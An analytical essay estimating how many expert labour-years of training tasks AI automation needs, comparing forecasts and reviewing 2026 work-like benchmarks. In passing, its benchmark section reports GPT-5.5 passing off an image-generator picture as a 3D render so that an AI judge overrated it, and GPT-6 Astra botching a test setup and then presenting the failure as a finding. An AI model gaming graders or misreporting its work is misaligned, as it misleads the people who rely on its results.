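In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt expected the automation of environment building to arrive gradually, without a sudden jump at some threshold, because models will help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to create a new class of high-quality environment. To do that mostly alone, a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which Greenblatt expected in about three years.

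GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week doesn't show that models have reached this point, because METR measures it at a 50% success rate. But progress has been faster than many forecasters expected, so Greenblatt's date of around 2028 may be too late. On the gradual view, the hours needed to build each task-hour would fall a little with each generation of models, first in coding and later in work that is hard to grade.

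### Quality control

More expert hours don't automatically produce more good tasks. According to Foody, Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. That is many times the number that even the compute-based estimate would require. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said that their company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the quality customers want.

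AI assistance adds to the problem. A researcher at a smaller AI company asked how a manager can be sure that contractors aren't having language models do the work. A contractor who lets a model write the whole rubric saves time, but the rubric may contain the errors that the expert was supposed to catch. If reviewers reject half the finished tasks, each usable task takes twice as many hours to build.

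Some checks take as long as the task itself. When a model fails every attempt at a task, the task may be too hard for the model, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the reference answer is wrong. One founder's solution was to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer. Checking a million five-hour tasks this way would add 2,500 labour-years to the 5,000 spent building them. At $150 an hour, a single check of a 100-hour task would cost $15,000, which is more than companies now pay for almost any task.

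## How much timelines depend on the numbers

At Mercor's mid-2026 rate, experts would finish the occupation-based set of tasks (5,000 labour-years) in about a year and the compute-based set (88,000 labour-years) in the 2040s. But the industry is growing, and if supply doubled every year, the two sets would be finished about three years apart.

### Growth in supply

Suppose experts start out building tasks at a rate of R labour-years a year, and the rate doubles every d years. After t years they have built:

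total = (R × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. Setting the total equal to a requirement D and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = d × log₂(1 + D × ln 2 / (R × d))

The table uses Mercor's 5,000 labour-years a year for R. The last row allows for the compute-based estimate being ten times too low.

| Building labour required | Flat supply | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
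|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labour-years | 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 88,000 labour-years | 18 years | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 880,000 labour-years | 176 years | 11.9 years | 6.9 years | 4.0 years |

If yearly supply stays flat, a requirement ten times larger than estimated makes the wait ten times as long. If supply doubles every year, the same error adds at most 3.3 years, because each year's output slightly exceeds the total from all previous years.

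An error in the growth rate can cause a longer delay. If supply doubles every two years instead of every year, meeting the largest requirement takes five years longer. With supply still doubling every year, a requirement about 30 times as large would cause the same delay.

Doubling every year is a plausible middle value. Mercor's annualised revenue grew by about half between June and October 2026, a doubling time of seven or eight months. OpenAI's reported plan for 2025 to 2030 has spending growing more slowly, doubling every 20 months. Both figures measure money, so part of the growth may come from higher prices rather than more hours of work.

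AI assistance can raise output further. If the labour supply doubles and the hours needed per task halve every year, task output quadruples every year, which corresponds to the six-month column.

The timeline also depends on the starting rate. If the whole industry started at the 33,000 labour-years a year that $10 billion would buy and doubled that rate every year, it could meet the requirement of 88,000 labour-years in 1.5 years.

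### What could break the formula

The formula treats all labour as interchangeable, but a tax lawyer can't write radiology tasks. Building the largest set in 6.9 years would require about 615,000 people working full-time by the end, at a cost of $185 billion a year. Mercor's network is large enough to supply that many people in total, but a small specialism might run out of willing experts much earlier.

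Quality control raises the requirement. If reviewers reject half the finished tasks, D doubles. When supply doubles yearly, this adds almost a year to the longer waits. Checking the work could also slow the growth in supply, which would be worse.

Tasks also stop being useful as models improve and find them too easy. If half the useful library became too easy each year, a flat supply of 5,000 labour-years a year would never build up more than about 7,200 labour-years of useful tasks, because at that size the losses would match the additions. With the same losses, but with supply doubling every year, the library would still reach 88,000 labour-years. It would take 4.6 years, compared with 3.7 if no tasks became too easy.

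Training compute seems less likely to slow progress. Epoch AI estimates that it grows about fourfold a year, faster than the supply of tasks in most of the table. Compute could become the limit if the typical task took hundreds of hours, or if models had to wait for real customers and colleagues to respond.

The most serious problem is work that nobody can grade reliably. More expert hours don't help if experts can't turn their judgement into a grader that a model can't exploit. The supply of usable tasks for such work stays near zero, and the formula gives no date.

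Even where it works, the formula gives only the date when enough tasks will exist. Developers still have to train models on them, and employers have to decide to use those models.

### Five years, given the data

In June 2025, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a forecast that depends explicitly on data. Douglas said existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right kinds of data (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*). Bricken expected that automation within five years. Douglas thought the number of white-collar workers was very likely to drop within two years and almost certain to do so within five, even if AI progress stalled.

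Neither of them put a number on "enough", at least in Nolan's account, but we can estimate one with the formula. Their five years end in mid-2030, three and a half years after December 2026. If experts start at 5,000 labour-years a year and that rate doubles yearly, they would build another 74,000 labour-years' worth of tasks by then. That is about 15 times the occupation-based requirement and slightly less than the compute-based one. The forecast is therefore reasonable on supply alone, but it is doubtful whether "the right kinds of data" can exist for work that is hard to grade.

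### Better environments as part of the trend

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt doubted some people's 2025 prediction that progress would jump suddenly once AI companies replaced their crude early environments with good ones. Greenblatt argued that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would keep the existing trend going, and without them progress would slow down.

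A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose a model's score rises by a fixed number of points whenever the stock of useful tasks doubles:

score = a + b × log₂(stock)

If the stock doubles every d years, the score rises linearly, by b points every d years. A one-time advance that made every task twice as useful would bring each future score forward by d years, but the score would then keep rising at the same rate as before.

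Greenblatt considered the objection that companies had barely started to improve their environments. He replied that, even if this were true, they would have to divert effort from other projects that were nearly as valuable. Another objection was that companies had been botching their largest training runs and would progress faster once they fixed the problems. Greenblatt thought that even a gain equivalent to four times the compute would add only about half a year of progress. He counted perhaps two advances in 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at a substantial scale and, less certainly, the scaling up of pretraining.

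Progress would still be fast if the trend merely continued. By simple extrapolation, Greenblatt expected that in about three years, around 2028, models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

Progress has since been faster than that date implied. If METR's time horizon, about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027. It's unclear whether environments caused the acceleration, because companies also had more compute and better algorithms and were using AI much more heavily in their own research.

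### Long forecasts from a company that sells environments

The founders of Mechanize gave much later dates in 2025, although their business depends on environments working. According to The Decoder, Barnett estimated that agents able to do any computer-based job were 10 to 20 years away, and Besiroglu and Erdil estimated 20 to 30 years. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil on his podcast at the company's launch and titled the first chapter "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

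A shortage of tasks can't easily explain such distant dates. If supply started at 5,000 labour-years per year and doubled annually, more than 10 million people would be building tasks full-time within 11 years. A forecast of 20 or 30 years therefore implies that growth will stop early, or that something other than the number of tasks is the obstacle. With no growth, meeting the compute-based requirement would take 18 years, which is within the founders' range, but that would be an odd assumption for founders of a young company in a fast-growing industry.

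Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind and shortened his forecast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040, as of November 2026, while his 2025 estimate pointed to 2045–2055. The change may be larger than it looks, because full automation could include physical work and the earlier estimate covered only jobs done at a computer.

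In that debate, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development without much more compute or real-world data. In the scenario they discussed, better models do better AI research with the same chips and roughly the same non-synthetic data, and progress compounds through many orders of magnitude. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

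Kokotajlo also expected automated research to remove many of the limits of current models, including how much data they need to learn something. If he is right, most estimates of the required number of tasks will be out of date before anyone has built that many. The estimates matter more if Erdil is right, because real-world data would then remain a constraint for longer.

### Learning on the job

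Patel took a different view of the same industry in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for environments that taught models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models would soon learn such skills on the job, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. People can start work without first practicing every program they might ever use.

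Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has its own small tasks. An employer can hire a person without building a training programme for each task.

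He accepted that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once, during training, rather than separately at every company that uses it. But he thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company, and concluded that no fixed set of skills taught in advance would be enough to automate even a single job. He expected models to need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do.

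Suppose a million workplaces each needed 100 tasks of their own, and each task took ten hours to build, which is Foody's figure. By the formula, building them all would take 500,000 labour-years and cost $150 billion. With yearly doubling, it would take about six years. Covering even this many local skills would therefore be possible if workplaces didn't change. But they change their software, staff and customers all the time, and few of them would pay experts to keep writing tasks about how they work.

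A commenter on an online forum disagreed with Patel, arguing that AI companies already find valuable skills their models lack, build environments for them and add those environments to the next large training run. In the commenter's view, a company could keep doing this until it had automated most jobs, perhaps within a decade, even if its models still learned far less efficiently than people.

The commenter gave three reasons why the process might speed up. First, models already generalise to some extent. The commenter believed Claude had been getting better at Pokémon without training on it, and models trained on enough varied work might eventually pick up new tasks from a few examples. Second, AI is automating parts of the process. Third, faster AI research could produce a better way of learning within a few years. The commenter gave this view substantial weight but was not sure of it,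 and wanted someone to estimate the cost of giving every major job the attention that maths and coding receive.

On the assumptions behind the labour totals, that cost is between $1.5 billion and $26 billion, so money wouldn't stop the process, but the kind of work in Patel's example could. The list of missing skills gets shorter if each round of training covers skills that thousands of workplaces share. But if most of the remaining skills are specific to one workplace, a company can keep adding tasks without covering many whole jobs. The commenter's reply is therefore strongest for standardised work such as payroll, and weaker for jobs that depend on knowing one organisation well.

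### Experience from deployment

Models could also learn from the work they do for customers. Patel describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that many copies of a model do different jobs and a central model then learns from all their experience. A million copies, each doing 2,000 hours' worth of human work a year, would pass Barnett and colleagues' 10,000 calendar years of task time in about 16 days.

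Most of that experience would come without a grader. A customer might accept a report, ask for changes or stop replying, and none of these clearly shows which steps were good or bad. Still, the signals come from real work, so nobody has to invent the scenario or clone the software.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge discussed the method's limits with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese-language account of the conversation, O'Neill said that the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on internal benchmarks every five hours, then releases it if it has improved and otherwise discards it.

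Repeated small updates for a single company are harder. O'Neill said that a model trained to imitate examples starts to lose general abilities after several hundred such updates. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights much less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep training new base models.

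All three expected the time between updates to shrink from about three months to weeks, then days, then hours. If that happens, prepared tasks would matter mainly for giving a model the common skills to be useful on its first day. Schulman thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years. Patel asked what might have gone wrong if no such leap had happened by 2036. Millidge suggested that models could excel on every benchmark and still struggle outside the simulation.

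### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026 Patel sharply shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reasons concern the speed of AI research, and he gives no new estimate of how much task data models need. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI heavily. Models had gone from struggling with school maths competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits models even better than maths does, because a company can use any method that measurably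 improves training, even if it yields no new theory.

Eleven months earlier, Patel thought this route was very implausible. He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a model with that ability. He has since changed his mind about whether limited models can invent better ways of learning, but his new forecast is still compatible with his old view that teaching skills one by one is a poor way to automate the economy.

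In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader, Cindy Wu, who objected that data and environments largely define what counts as progress, and that he had overlooked this by assuming AI would automate data. Patel agrees that data is a large part of progress. He cites a study he funded, led by the Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI systems that do research to be able to do it too.

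The study answers the objection for pretraining but much less well for job training, which requires expertise that filtering web pages doesn't. Someone who writes a rubric for a contract, for example, needs to know whether a liability clause is sound. Patel also says that current models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. His forecast depends on future models learning far more efficiently, not on today's models being nearly good enough at most jobs.

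The next table shows how much labour would go into tasks before each forecast date, counting from December 2026 and starting at 5,000 labour-years a year.

| Forecast | Years away | Labour-years built, flat supply | Labour-years built, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: half of month-long technical tasks by about 2028 | 2 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Patel, November 2026: expert level in every field by 2030 | 3 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
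| Douglas and Bricken: white-collar work by mid-2030 | 3.5 | 18,000 | 74,000 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, December 2025: human-level learning on the job, 2030–2035 | 4–9 | 20,000–45,000 | 110,000–3.7 million |
| Erdil, November 2026: full automation by 2040 | 13 | 65,000 | 59 million |

Every forecast in the table leaves enough time to build the occupation-based set, even if supply stays flat. But the compute-based set would be ready in the second half of 2030 if supply doubled every year, a few months after Douglas and Bricken's date and about a decade before Erdil's. Someone who accepted Erdil's date would therefore need a reason other than the number of tasks, such as work that is hard to grade or physical jobs that require better robots.

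### Results on job-like tests in 2026

Tests that resemble paid work give a partial check on these positions. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the model's version.

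When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

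A percentage can't keep doubling, so the odds of success (completed projects divided by failed ones) are a better measure of the pace. The odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, a 27-fold increase in just over a year. At that rate, models would complete 90% of the projects by about September 2027. But the remaining projects may need abilities that models lack, and the test conditions have also become more favourable. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticised the first one's work, and allowed up to $150 per project instead of the usual $50.

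The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that would take a person longer. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. For this kind of work, a developer might gain more from adding tasks in fields missing from the training data than longer tasks in fields it already covers.

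The same tests show why grading remains a bottleneck. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each file and decided whether a client would accept it. After calibration, the judge matched human decisions on older models, but it overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude. A developer who trained on this judge's scores could reward such fakes.

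Scores on GDPval rose much earlier. Epoch AI reported that models had matched experts on it by February 2026, while Opus 4.6, from around the same time, completed only 4.2% of the Remote Labor Index. The two tests cover different fields, and GDPval's self-contained prompts may also have made it easier.

Other tests in late 2026 gave results in between. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a business automation test and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Fable 5.2 led with 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough to add to a real project. In September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and legal work, and Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 82.4%.

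*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including graphic design and planning research. The models met 65% of the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet, but Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. A month later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to meet the standard for a human employee's work, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

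### Which estimates ran high or low

To compare these results with the estimates, we need a rough idea of how many tasks developers already have. If supply has been doubling every year, the total built so far is about 1.4 times the current year's output (R × d / ln 2). If the whole industry spends $10 billion a year, which is near the top of the available estimates, that total represents 48,000 labour-years of building. At two building hours per task-hour, this work would have produced about 5,400 calendar years of task time.

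No single company has all the expert-built tasks, because buyers often pay for exclusive access. So models probably reached professional standard on GDPval, and 41% on the Remote Labor Index, with far less than 10,000 years of expert-built task time. Barnett and colleagues' estimate therefore looks too high for well-specified assignments, unless automatically generated tasks made up the difference. It could still be right, or even too low, for the whole jobs they had in mind.

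The occupation-based estimate may be too low. It implies only 5,000 labour-years of building, and the industry has probably already done several times that much. Yet models still fail most of the freelance projects and can't do most of Epoch AI's work to Epoch's standard. The comparison isn't quite fair, because developers have concentrated on coding rather than spreading their tasks evenly over 894 occupations. But it gives some reason to doubt that 100 tasks for each item on an occupation's list would be enough.

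The scores fit the view that prepared tasks still matter. Models do best on APEX-Agents, which covers three professions that Mercor sells training tasks for, and worse on video production and Epoch AI's research planning. Differences in difficulty and scoring could also explain the gap, because earning 65% of the points on a rubric isn't comparable with solving 82% of tasks.

The forecasts are harder to score because most of their dates are years away. Events have moved faster than Greenblatt extrapolated, and Erdil and Patel now both forecast earlier dates. Epoch AI's experience also gives some support to the forum commenter's view that automation will be gradual, one skill at a time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Its designers still make the graphics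 that require judgement, for example about what to leave out.
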